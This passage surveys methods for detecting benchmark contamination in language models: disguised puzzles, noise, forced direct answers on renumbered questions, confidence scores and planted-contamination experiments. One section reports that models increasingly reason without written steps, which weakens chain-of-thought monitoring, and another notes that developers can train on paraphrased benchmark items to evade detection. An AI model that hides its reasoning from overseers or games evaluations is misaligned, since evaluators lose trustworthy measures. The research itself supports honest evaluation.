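Models may also do worse on rewritten problems because they can no longer use legitimate knowledge. Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LINGOLY-TOO* with 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each problem gives words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver must work out the language's rules from them. The researchers removed the language's name and consistently swapped its letters for others, making up to six disguised versions of each problem.

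Swapping letters at random could destroy the rule the solver needs to find. In Turkish, for example, the suffix meaning "without" is "-siz" after e or i and "-suz" after o or u. The swaps must keep e paired with i and o paired with u, or the pattern becomes much harder to see. The researchers therefore wrote separate swapping rules for each problem, and two medallists from the international competition confirmed that a sample of the disguised puzzles could still be solved by the same steps.

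The best models scored about 59% on the original puzzles, while the top score on the disguised ones was 48%, by GPT-5. Stored answers probably explain little of this difference. Khouja and colleagues also tested four models on five problems from the 2025 competition before they were online. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still fell from 25% to 15% when the problems were disguised, and GPT-4o from 16% to 9%. These models could not have memorised the answers, but they may have known something about the languages.

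Another experiment removed the example sentences, so the puzzles could no longer be solved by reasoning. GPT-4o got 8% of the answers right in the original spelling and 2% in the disguised versions. In one case, it translated "A doctor went to Wales" into correct Welsh. Together, the disguised versions and the unpublished problems suggest that such answers came from knowledge of the language. In a test that used only the original spelling, they would have looked like memorisation of the benchmark.

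Unfamiliar spelling may also make the puzzles harder. In a randomised trial with 172 people who spoke only English, those given disguised puzzles scored about six points lower than those given the originals, although chance could explain the gap (p = 0.059). Reasoning models lost 5.8 points on the same six puzzles. Unfamiliarity alone might therefore explain their whole loss on these puzzles, which were among the easiest in the benchmark.

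The disguise also breaks words into unusual tokens. To see whether this explains the fall, Khouja and colleagues gave Aya-23-35B, an older multilingual model, the foreign text in three forms:

| Form of the text | Original spelling | Disguised spelling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tokens | 8.7% | 5.0% | 3.7 points |
| A dash between characters | 5.1% | 4.5% | 0.6 points |
| One token per character | 5.3% | 3.5% | 1.8 points |

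Splitting the text into single characters did not help the model with the disguised puzzles, so Khouja and colleagues conclude that tokenisation alone does not explain the fall. But the difference between the two spellings shrank by half or more once the original text had unfamiliar tokens too. Perhaps the model can use what it knows about a language only when it sees the usual tokens, in which case this experiment cannot separate knowledge from tokenisation. The experiment also tested only one model, which solved fewer than 9% of the puzzles in any form, and the altered forms produced about nine times as many unusable answers.

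GPT-5's results varied a good deal between disguised versions of the same question. Its score falls from 48% to 29% if only its worst result on each question counts. All the disguised versions were new to the model, so memory of the originals can't explain this variation. Some of the drop is inevitable, because taking the worst of several attempts lowers any score that varies by chance.

### Newer models

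Most of the losses in these experiments come from models released in 2024 and 2025. More recent results suggest that leading models handle altered text better. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 text transformations to problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 and tested eight models. The leading models were largely unaffected, while accuracy fell by up to 54% on average for open models. Claude was an exception among the leading models because it refused many of the altered prompts, which is little evidence of what it had memorised.

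The steady scores don't rule out memorisation, because both competitions were already public and changing only the text leaves the old answers correct. Changing the problems so that their answers change would be a better test, but strong models may pass that too. On MathConstruct, which has several numerical versions of its problems, GPT-5 later scored 82.0%, compared with 60.5% for the best model in the original evaluation. A model that can solve every version may still have memorised the original answer, so experimenters also need to limit how much it can work out, for example by changing the numbers and making the model answer directly.

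## Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This makes degraded-input tests harder to interpret, because it gives a model that has never seen a question more ways to get it right. On noisy arithmetic problems, for instance, Qwen3-30B often wrote a clean version of the problem before solving it.

A modest improvement in text recovery can considerably weaken the evidence for memorisation. In the earlier example of an open numeric question, a correct answer made memorisation 96% likely, because a model that had not memorised the question would succeed only 1% of the time. If written reasoning lets such a model restore more of the missing text and succeed 10% of the time, the probability of memorisation falls to 70%.

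Reasoning also makes it harder to tell question recall from answer recall, since a model that restores a question from memory can then solve it. And it can hide memorisation even when the question is intact. Lan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct problems from GSM8K's training set, which Alibaba had used to train it. With reasoning allowed, the model had similar scores on the original problems (95.8%), paraphrased ones (94.6%) and versions with new numbers (96.2%), so the scores gave no sign that it had trained on the originals.

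Reasoning may also explain an odd result in the word-removal experiments. With nouns removed, Grok 4.7 retained 43% of its above-chance accuracy on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, while the models that answered directly retained clearly more on MNLI than on ANLI. Perhaps Grok 4.7 could infer some of the missing nouns on ANLI, where there are fewer cues to rely on. But Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could not switch its reasoning off to check, and they tested it on only the first 400 items of each task. With so few items, the MNLI figure is uncertain by about 13 points in either direction. Grok 4.7's true gap between the two benchmarks could be as large as the 13-point gap for Mistral Large 3, which they also scored on raw accuracy.

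### Reasoning about noise

Reasoning doesn't always help a model see through noise, so its effect on a decay curve is hard to predict. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on tasks that require tools such as a search engine. They made the users' instructions ambiguous or contradictory, or made the tools fail or return incomplete and misleading results. Accuracy fell by 20.8% on average, and reasoning models were less robust than the others in most scenarios. The researchers read the reasoning and found that these models often mistook the noise for an important signal and built a logical-looking argument around it.

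Results from models tested both with and without reasoning are more mixed than that summary, as reasoning seems to help in some settings and hurt in others. With faulty tools on one set of conversational tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet lost 32% of its score without reasoning and 22% with it. On search tasks, Qwen3-Max lost 23% without reasoning and 33% with it.

Wang and colleagues kept every task solvable, so a fall in accuracy in their tests is not evidence for or against memorisation. But their results give another reason not to treat a steep decay curve as a sign that a benchmark is clean. A reasoning model might recognise a damaged question and still fail because it tries to interpret the typing errors.

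### Returning to the familiar problem

Reasoning models can also read a condition correctly and then reject it. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered well-known puzzles and competition problems so that the usual solution no longer worked. In a classic puzzle about breeding rabbits, the number of pairs follows the Fibonacci sequence. In the altered version, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so the number never changes. A model without extended reasoning got this right, but a reasoning model concluded that "permanently" must mean "temporarily" and produced the Fibonacci sequence. In another case, a puzzle stated that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, a famous problem about moving discs between pegs, and a model dismissed the statement as a typing error.

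Jang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the same family, on 34 altered AIME problems and 50 altered MATH-500 problems. They had another language model read the start of each attempt and judge whether the solver had understood the new condition. Among the attempts that passed this check, the ordinary model solved 59% of the AIME problems and the reasoning model 49%. On MATH-500 the figures were 56% and 48%. The margins of error are six to eight points, so chance could explain either difference, although the ordinary model scored higher on both sets.

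They also compared each paragraph of reasoning with the solutions to the original and the altered problem. In wrong answers from reasoning models, the reasoning tended to resemble the original solution more as it went on, so a model may start by solving the altered problem and drift towards the familiar original. Accuracy held up until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution than to the altered one, and then dropped sharply.

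The same drift could raise a model's score on degraded versions of famous problems, where the familiar version is the right guess. Neither a higher score on these nor a wrong answer to an altered problem shows that the model has stored the answer itself, because the familiar version may have led it only to a familiar method.

### Removing the reasoning and keeping the question

Lan and colleagues avoid damaged text altogether. They leave the question whole and remove the reasoning instead:

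1. Make the model answer each original question at once, with no written steps.
2. Write a version of each question with new wording and new numbers, which needs the same method but usually has a different answer.
3. Make the model answer the new versions at once too.
4. Compare the two scores.

In one original problem, Jack has a 12-inch stack of six books, with 80 pages to the inch, so the average book has 160 pages. In the new version, Emily has a 15-inch stack of five notebooks, with 90 pages to the inch, so the average notebook has 270 pages.

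The test needs both the forced direct answer and the new numbers. A model that can write out its reasoning will probably get 160 and 270 right, whether or not it has memorised the 160. If the model must answer at once but sees only the original question, a correct 160 could come from memory or from arithmetic done internally. If a model often gets the originals right and the new versions wrong without written reasoning, it has probably memorised some of the answers.

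A simple calculation shows how much reasoning can hide. Let h be the share of questions that a model can solve without memory, and r the share for which it has a usable stored answer. Assume that it is no more likely to have stored the answers to questions it can solve than to the rest. It will then get a share h of the new versions right and h + (1 − h) × r of the originals, which leaves a gap of

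(1 − h) × r.

If r is 0.3 and the model can solve 30% of the questions without written steps (h = 0.3), the gap is 21 percentage points. If reasoning raises h to 0.96, the gap shrinks to about one point, even though the model has memorised just as much.

### Forcing the answer and matching the questions

With an open model, an experimenter can write the beginning of the model's response. Lan and colleagues started each response with "The final answer is" and an opened answer box, so the model had to fill in the answer. Hosted models don't usually allow this, so for those the researchers added an instruction to give only the final answer, with no reasoning or explanation.

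The new questions must be as hard as the old ones, or a difference in difficulty could explain the gap. The language model o3-mini wrote each new version with numbers of about the same size, and two other models had to agree that the solution was correct. Five students then checked 100 of the new questions from each of two benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. They found 99 correct in each set, and judged 93 and 94, respectively, equal in difficulty to the originals. They thought most of the rest were harder, but these were too few to explain a large gap.

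The table shows how accurate the models are when forced to answer directly. Their technical reports confirm that they were trained on the MATH and GSM8K training sets listed. Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned GSM1K, a set of new school problems, to match GSM8K. It appeared after both models tested on it had been trained.

| Model and questions | Original | Paraphrased | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
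| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH training set | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH training set | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K training set | 29.7% | 27.3% | 21.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B, MATH training set | 22.1% | – | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K (unseen) | 23.3% | – | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K (unseen) | 16.0% | – | 18.3% |

Qwen2.5-Math scored 18.0 points higher on the MATH problems it had trained on than on the versions with new numbers. The gap on GSM1K was 1.1 points. By the formula above, an 18-point gap would mean the model had usable stored answers to about 26% of the MATH problems.

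When the questions were paraphrased but kept their original numbers, the model lost only about a third of those 18 points, so most of its stored answers survived the change of wording. This makes the test useful for detecting developers who train on paraphrased benchmark questions to avoid being caught, which a partial-prompt test could easily miss.

The gap varies a good deal between models, however. Olmo 3 had also trained on MATH, but its gap was only 5.1 points. A model that has seen a question in training can't always recall the answer.

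Neat answers could also explain the gaps on MATH. Problem setters for competitions tend to choose numbers that lead to a simple result, such as 8 or 1/2, and changing the numbers may produce a messier one that is harder to guess. GSM1K is a poor check on this because it contains school arithmetic. Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad problems, provides a better one. Lan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math further on paraphrases of half the Omni-MATH problems and held back the other half. The test found strong evidence of contamination on the trained half and little on the other. If neat answers were the main cause, both halves should have shown a clear gap.

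A developer could also train on versions with changed numbers. Lan and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B, using three paraphrased and three renumbered versions of each question. The model still scored 39.2% on the originals and 28.6% on versions it had not seen. With enough variety in training, the gap might close because the model had learned to solve that type of problem. Lan and colleagues would count that as real ability rather than contamination.

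### From a gap to a confidence score

Lan and colleagues convert the gap into a p-value and then into a score called contamination confidence. When answers are marked right or wrong, the p-value comes from McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where the model got one version right and the other wrong. If memory played no part, the model should have got the original right in about half of those pairs.

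The next step turns the p-value into a Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio for the benchmark as a whole. For p below 1/e, or about 0.37, the largest value the factor could have is

B = 1 / (−e × p × ln p),

where e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. For larger p-values they set B to 1. The confidence score is

C = B / (B + 1).

If p = 0.01, its natural logarithm is −4.605, so the denominator is 2.718 × 0.01 × 4.605, or about 0.125. B is therefore about 8, and the score is 8/9, or 0.89.

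It would be easy to read this as an 89% probability that the benchmark is contaminated, but that depends on the prior, the probability of contamination before the test. Lan and colleagues set the prior at 0.5, so that it cancels out of the formula. With a prior π, the full expression is

C = B × π / (B × π + 1 − π).

For a benchmark that appeared only shortly before the model, a prior of 0.05 might be more reasonable, and the same result would give a posterior of 0.30. For an old public benchmark with a prior of 0.9, the posterior would be 0.99. Lan and colleagues chose 0.5 to avoid a subjective judgement, but that choice is also subjective, and it treats a benchmark from last month and one from 2021 as equally suspect.

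Since B is the largest factor that the p-value allows, 0.89 is also a ceiling on the probability, not a best estimate.

The score also depends heavily on the number of questions. On 50 Omni-MATH questions, the further-trained Qwen2.5-Math got 28% of the originals and 18% of the new versions right, for a score of 0.58. On 100 questions it had the same two accuracies, but the score rose to 0.79. On 1,000 questions, with almost the same gap between the accuracies, the score reached 1.00. Lan and colleagues describe the score as a measure of how severe the contamination is as well as how likely, but the severity is easier to see in the gap.

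### Stored questions without stored answers

Qwen2.5-Math-7B could restore more than half of the MATH-500 problems from a fragment, but the partial-prompt tests didn't show how many of the answers it had stored. Forcing a model to answer without reasoning first can help with this question. When Lan and colleagues tested a Qwen2.5-Math model this way on MATH-500, it answered 34.0% of the original problems correctly and 32.4% of the new versions. The gap is far too small to show that it had stored many answers.

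A more sensitive measure did find a difference. Lan and colleagues also recorded the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, taking the geometric mean over the answer's tokens. An answer whose two tokens had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 would get √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6. This measure averaged 0.33 for the originals and 0.26 for the new versions, which gave a score above 0.998. The model apparently had some trace of the original answers, but usually not enough to change what it wrote.

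Question recall would explain both results better than answer recall. The comparison is loose, though, because the partial-prompt test used the base model, and further training may have weakened the links to stored answers. The model could also assign higher probabilities to the original problems' answers because they are neat, even if it had not memorised them.

Among hosted models, GPT-4o scored 38.0% on the MATH-500 originals and 32.9% on the new versions, with a confidence score of 0.98. GPT-5.1 scored 39.6% and 37.6%, with a confidence score of 0.55. Lan and colleagues say they have no independent evidence of why the two models differ and draw no conclusion about GPT-5.1's training data.

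### When a model won't stop reasoning

These results for hosted models depend on whether the models followed the instruction to answer directly, which they mostly did. On GSM8K, both models always gave a bare answer. On MATH-500, GPT-5.1 gave one at least 98.6% of the time, while GPT-4o gave one for 94.2% of the originals and 92.8% of the new versions. GPT-4o therefore reasoned slightly more often on the new versions, which would tend to narrow its gap.

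Hidden reasoning is a greater concern, because a hosted model can work through a problem out of sight and show only the answer. It would then get nearly all the originals and new versions right, and the test would miss any contamination. The reported token counts for GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 included no reasoning tokens. GPT-5.1's accuracy supports this, since it solved only about 55% of GSM8K's school problems when it had to answer at once. Lan and colleagues expect that instructions like theirs may work less well as developers train models to reason step by step. The test isn't possible for Grok 4.7, which always reasons.

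Even a model that obeys can now do much more without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on those tests, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. Earlier models had managed problems of about six minutes at most.

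Models will probably keep getting better at reasoning without written steps, because the changes that help are ones developers work on anyway. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) found that OpenAI's models do this better when their base model is better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes also help.

A high score on forced direct answers is therefore weaker evidence of memorisation than it was for the 7-billion-parameter models in Lan and colleagues' main experiments. Testers have to rely more on the versions with new numbers, because only those show how much the model can work out internally. The new versions must also closely match the originals in difficulty. If they are even a few points harder, a clean model will look slightly contaminated, and the real difference between clean and contaminated models may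 be only a few points.

By the formula for the gap, a model that can solve 90% of a benchmark internally and has stored answers to 30% of it has an expected gap of only three points, which is hard to distinguish from chance on a benchmark of 500 questions. *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that later training can make contamination even harder to detect. An experimenter can widen the gap again by choosing problems that the model cannot solve immediately, but for the strongest models those problems now have to be very hard.

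## Comparison groups and measures

A model might answer 90% of an old benchmark's questions correctly, and 60% after an experimenter damages the questions. The test for memorisation depends on how far the 60% exceeds the score the same model would have got on the damaged questions if it had not memorised the benchmark. Nobody can observe that score for a finished model, so experimenters estimate it from a comparison group.

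### Three comparison groups

| Comparison | Rival explanation it addresses | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Old questions against unseen ones, same model | Shortcuts and text recovery that work on any question of this kind | The unseen questions may be harder or differently written |
| One model against others, same questions | These particular questions give away their answers even when damaged | The other models may have memorised the questions too, or may cope worse with damage in general |
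| One model before and after training on the questions | Both of the above | Deliberate training may leave a different kind of memory from accidental contamination |

One doubt about comparing old and new LeetCode tasks was that the new, unseen ones might be harder. Comparing several models on the same questions, as Anand did across model families, avoids that problem.

The third comparison requires control over the training data. *LeakScale* (2026) points out that training on a question may not change a model's behaviour, so it treats contamination as an intervention, in which the experimenter decides what the model sees and measures how much the exposure changes the score. Many experimenters give a finished model further training instead of pre-training one from scratch. According to *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024), this is easier with large models but gives a less clear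 picture of contamination scattered through pre-training data.

### Subtracting one fall from another

Difference-in-differences compares how far accuracy falls on the two sets of questions:

(old intact − old damaged) − (new intact − new damaged).

If accuracy falls from 90% to 75% on old questions and from 88% to 50% on new ones, the old drop minus the new drop is 15 − 38, or −23 points. When questions are degraded, memory should make this difference negative, because accuracy should fall less on the old questions. When problems are rewritten to have new answers, memory should make it positive.

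The subtraction removes anything that affects both sets equally, such as trouble with unusual tokens or a tendency to decline damaged questions. It is valid only if a model that had memorised neither set would lose the same number of points on both. An experimenter can check this by testing a model trained before either set existed, since the difference should then be close to zero.

### When the scale decides the verdict

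Suppose that accuracy falls from 90% to 60% on old questions and from 40% to 20% on new ones. The old set loses 30 points and the new set 20, so the difference-in-differences is +10, which gives no sign of memorisation. In relative terms, however, the old set loses a third of its correct answers and the new set loses half. The smaller relative loss on the old questions does suggest memorisation.

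Both calculations are correct, but they make different assumptions about how degrading the input affects a model that has not memorised the questions. The table shows what each assumption predicts for the new questions, given the fall in accuracy on the old ones. The third assumption uses odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. A fall from 90% to 60% divides the odds by six, from 9 to 1.5.

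| What damage does to both sets, without memory | Predicted score on damaged new questions | What the actual 20% suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the same number of points | 10% | No memory: the old set lost more than expected |
| Removes the same share of correct answers | 27% | Memory: the old set lost less than expected |
| Divides the odds by the same number | 10% | No memory: the old set lost more than expected |

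The best assumption depends on the damage. If an experimenter deletes an essential number from a random third of the questions, a model that has not memorised them should lose about a third of its correct answers on either set, whatever its starting score. If mild noise makes every question slightly harder, it is more plausible that the odds of a correct answer fall by the same factor on both sets. The experimenter should choose the measure before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to pick the one that supports a preferred conclusion.

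The answer format matters too. If these were four-option questions, 20% would be slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the new set would have fallen as far as guessing allows, so its 20-point loss could understate the effect of the damage. Retention, which is calculated after subtracting chance from the scores, would be 54% for the old questions and below zero for the new ones.

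A low starting score can also make a model look robust. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) added meaningless text to questions and found that GPT-4.1's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, barely changed. But the model solved only 3.8% of the questions before the text was added, so its score could not have fallen much.

Ceiling effects also hide differences in difficulty. A model may score 100% on two test sets even though one is much easier for it. Mildly degrading the inputs could then lower its score on the harder set alone, even if it has memorised neither.

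### Matching on clean accuracy

If both sets start from the same accuracy, the three measures always agree about which set lost more. This is a strong reason to compare old and new questions that a model answers equally well when they are intact. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) provides another reason, having found that models tend to become more consistent on a benchmark as their scores approach the maximum. A set that starts at 90% may therefore withstand changes better than one that starts at 40%, whether or not the model has memorised any of it.

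Difficulty also matters in comparisons that involve no damaged inputs. *ConStat* (2024) detects contamination by comparing a model's scores on a benchmark and a similar reference benchmark, so it has to correct for differences in difficulty between the two. Difficulty can also vary within one benchmark. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's experiments, the items with cues in the hypothesis were easier even when intact.

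Matching old and new questions by the model's score on intact text can mislead, because memorisation may have raised its score on the old ones. Suppose a model could solve only 40% of the old questions without memorised answers but reaches 90% with them. New questions that it solves 90% of the time would be much easier than the old ones. If the damage blocks recall on some of the old questions, the model has to solve hard problems from damaged text, and its accuracy could fall further than on the new set. The test would then miss the contamination. Matching the sets on their difficulty for people, or for models that have seen neither set, avoids this problem.

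Luck can also distort the selection. If an experimenter keeps only the questions a model passed in a single trial, these may include questions it solves only half the time. Its accuracy on those questions will then appear to fall from 100% to about 50% on retesting, even if the input is undamaged. The experimenter can avoid this by selecting questions with one set of runs and measuring the starting accuracy with another.

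### Experiments with planted contamination

Experimenters who contaminate a model themselves know which test questions it was trained on. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the largest such comparison of altered benchmarks in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*. They started with 14 models, discarded four that showed signs of contamination, and trained the other ten on the questions of five benchmarks. They mixed the questions with 20,000 unrelated examples for mild contamination, and trained on the questions alone, three times, for intensive contamination. They then tried 20 ways of altering the questions.

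The main measure, resistance, is the share of altered questions on which the clean and contaminated copies of a model are both right or both wrong. On unaltered GSM8K problems, resistance after mild contamination was 0.748, so the training changed the result on about a quarter of the problems. Some of these were problems the models had solved before the training and failed after it.

One of the 20 alterations was to add typing errors, as in "Which statemnt best descibes the efect of the Sun". These hardly mattered on most of the benchmarks:

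| Benchmark | Resistance, unaltered | Resistance, typing errors | Resistance, translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.923 | 0.922 | 0.911 |
| MMLU | 0.882 | 0.883 | 0.880 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.794 | 0.792 | 0.784 |
| GSM8K | 0.748 | 0.743 | 0.744 |
| RepliQA | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.966 |

Light noise left the effects of training almost intact on four of the five benchmarks. Translation removed nearly all the effect on RepliQA, which asks about fictional entities, so a model can hardly answer from general knowledge. No change that kept a question's meaning gave significantly higher resistance than the unaltered questions on all five benchmarks.

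These results support the premise that a model can still recall memorised material when its input is degraded, but only for damage that any reader could repair. Sun and colleagues did not test degraded inputs.

A pre-training experiment gave nearly the opposite result. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, on web text that included 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored close to the uncontaminated baseline, but at around 100 copies their scores jumped to near the maximum.

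Schaeffer and colleagues then reworded the problems or changed their numbers. With up to 316 copies in the training data, no model solved more than 0.04% of either kind. Models this small can do almost no competition maths, so their failure on new numbers was predictable. They also failed on reworded problems, which is more surprising because the old answers were still correct. The second failure adds to the doubt about whether recall survives heavy noise, though they did not test damaged problems.

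The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which result is typical. Sun and colleagues used models at least nine times as large, which already had some ability on these benchmarks. Most of their questions were multiple choice, while the other experiment required models to write out a solution. The other experiment also trained its models on far more benchmark data than a commercial model would normally see. The MATH test set contains about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training data.

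In the same experiment, the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, affected recall. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, but only halved the scores of models trained on ten copies or fewer. Scores fell most on long solutions, because one wrong token can lead a model away from the memorised text. Comparisons of intact and damaged questions should therefore use the same temperature for both, and a low one if the aim is to detect memorised solutions.

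### Planting questions to measure the error

In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that developers plant some test questions in the training data at known rates and use them to correct the scores on the rest. They tested this on the Hubble models, which come in pairs. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary text, and the other on the same text plus questions from five benchmarks, each repeated up to 256 times. The ordinary model shows what the score would have been without contamination.

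The correction needs two estimates for each question. One is the probability c that the model has seen it, based on how probable the model finds its wording. The other is the probability k that the model would have answered correctly anyway, based on how a different model does. The question then counts as

c × k + (1 − c) × (observed result),

where the observed result is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. For example, a correct answer with c = 0.8 and k = 0.3 counts as 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.44 of a correct answer.

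Wei and colleagues simulated tests of 500 MMLU questions, 30% of them contaminated. The table gives the typical error of the score in percentage points.

| Contaminated questions | No correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions, seen once | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Random questions, seen 16 times | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Random questions, seen 64 or 256 times | 13.1 | 1.8 |
| Hard questions, seen 64 or 256 times | 29.2 | 15.4 |

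For questions seen only once, the correction slightly increased the error, because the model's probabilities barely distinguished them from unseen ones. It also left a large error when the contaminated questions were the hard ones. Only ten planted examples were needed to calibrate the estimate of what the model had seen, but the estimate of what it could have solved needed several hundred.

This method uses the model's probabilities on intact text, and Wei and colleagues did not test degraded inputs. But planted questions would be well suited to such tests, because researchers have mostly had to guess the two success rates in Bayes' rule, s for memorised items and u for the rest. A developer who planted a random half of a question set could damage both halves and measure the success rate on each. The rate on the planted half would show how often exposure leads to a correct answer after damage.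 This is more useful than s because nobody knows which exposed questions a model has retained. The main obstacle is that only developers can do this. The Hubble models were also trained on exact copies, so the results may not apply to paraphrased ones.

### Damaging the planted questions

No published study seems to have planted contamination and then traced how accuracy decays as noise increases. The closest is *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025), in which Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues used a single level of damage. For each of four small models, they chose 600 questions from MMLU and 600 from HellaSwag that the model had got wrong and found unfamiliar. They trained the model on a random 300 from each set and held back the rest, so the two halves should have been equally difficult.

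They then deleted all but the last seven words of each question, kept the options, and flagged the question as leaked if the model answered correctly. They scored the method by F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of leaked questions that the method finds. F1 ranged from 50.5% to 71.0% across the eight combinations of model and benchmark. Flagging every question would have scored 66.7%, and the method did worse than that in four of the eight combinations.

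Another method, which asks the model to write out the answer options and compares them with the originals, scored between 81.9% and 100% on the same questions. The models had therefore stored much of the text. But they did not always answer leaked questions correctly even when the questions were intact, so a test that relies on correct answers was bound to miss some leaked questions. F1 combines missed questions and false alarms into one score, and the options left in the degraded questions could easily have caused false alarms.

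*Memory Dial* (2026) varies memorisation more gradually, using a training setting that controls how strongly a model memorises. It also measures accuracy on altered questions from SWAG, a multiple-choice benchmark, at different values of the setting. It found no clear evidence that more memorisation made the models more or less robust. This is weak evidence against the basic prediction of degraded-input tests, since the result comes from one benchmark and the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect.

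The missing experiment would be simple. An experimenter could train a model on a random half of a new question set, add noise to both halves at several strengths, and compare the decay curves before and after training. If the curve flattened only for the trained half, memory would be the cause. Repeating this with different numbers of copies of each training question would show how much exposure is needed for the test to detect memorisation.

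### Changes that an average hides

A model can get the same score on two versions of a benchmark while answering different questions correctly. Sun and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly answers the first and second of five questions in one version, and the fourth and fifth in the other. Its accuracy is 40% both times, although four of its five results have changed.

Zhang and colleagues measured how common such changes are. They put about 10,000 tokens of invented words, made of random letters, in front of questions from four benchmarks. This neither degrades nor rewrites the questions, so ideally the results should not change. They ran each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it. The table shows results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, in percentage points.

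| Model | Change in average accuracy | Average change per question, ignoring direction | Average loss on the worst-affected 10% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's average did not change, but the model did much worse on some questions and much better on others. Random variation between runs can produce the same pattern. If a model solves a question half the time, two single runs on that question will disagree half the time, even with identical input. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated how much change to expect between repeated runs without the extra text, and subtracted that amount from the figures in the last two columns.

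The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. This weakens comparisons between models on single questions. If one model still answers a damaged question and four others fail, it may have memorised the question, but the difference could also be a quirk caused by meaningless text. Such quirks should largely cancel out over a whole benchmark.

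When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, the average change per question fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points. Tests that force a direct answer may therefore need more runs per question to give a stable result.

Changes in both directions also matter for degraded inputs. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 four-option questions when they are intact and 45 when they are damaged. It may have kept 45 of its original 60 correct answers, or it may have kept 35 and gained ten, the number expected from guessing on the 40 it had failed. The new successes are unlikely to be recall, because a model with a usable stored answer should normally have given it when the question was intact. Both cases give the same score, so distinguishing them requires reporting how many answers changed in each direction.

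Such changes also make a difference-in-differences less certain. With 100 questions in each set and the earlier falls of 30 and 20 points, the standard error of the 10-point difference is about 6 points if no wrong answers became right. If, in each set, ten wrong answers became right and ten more right answers became wrong, the falls would be the same but the standard error would be about 9 points. The experimenter could not rule out chance at the usual 5% level in either case.
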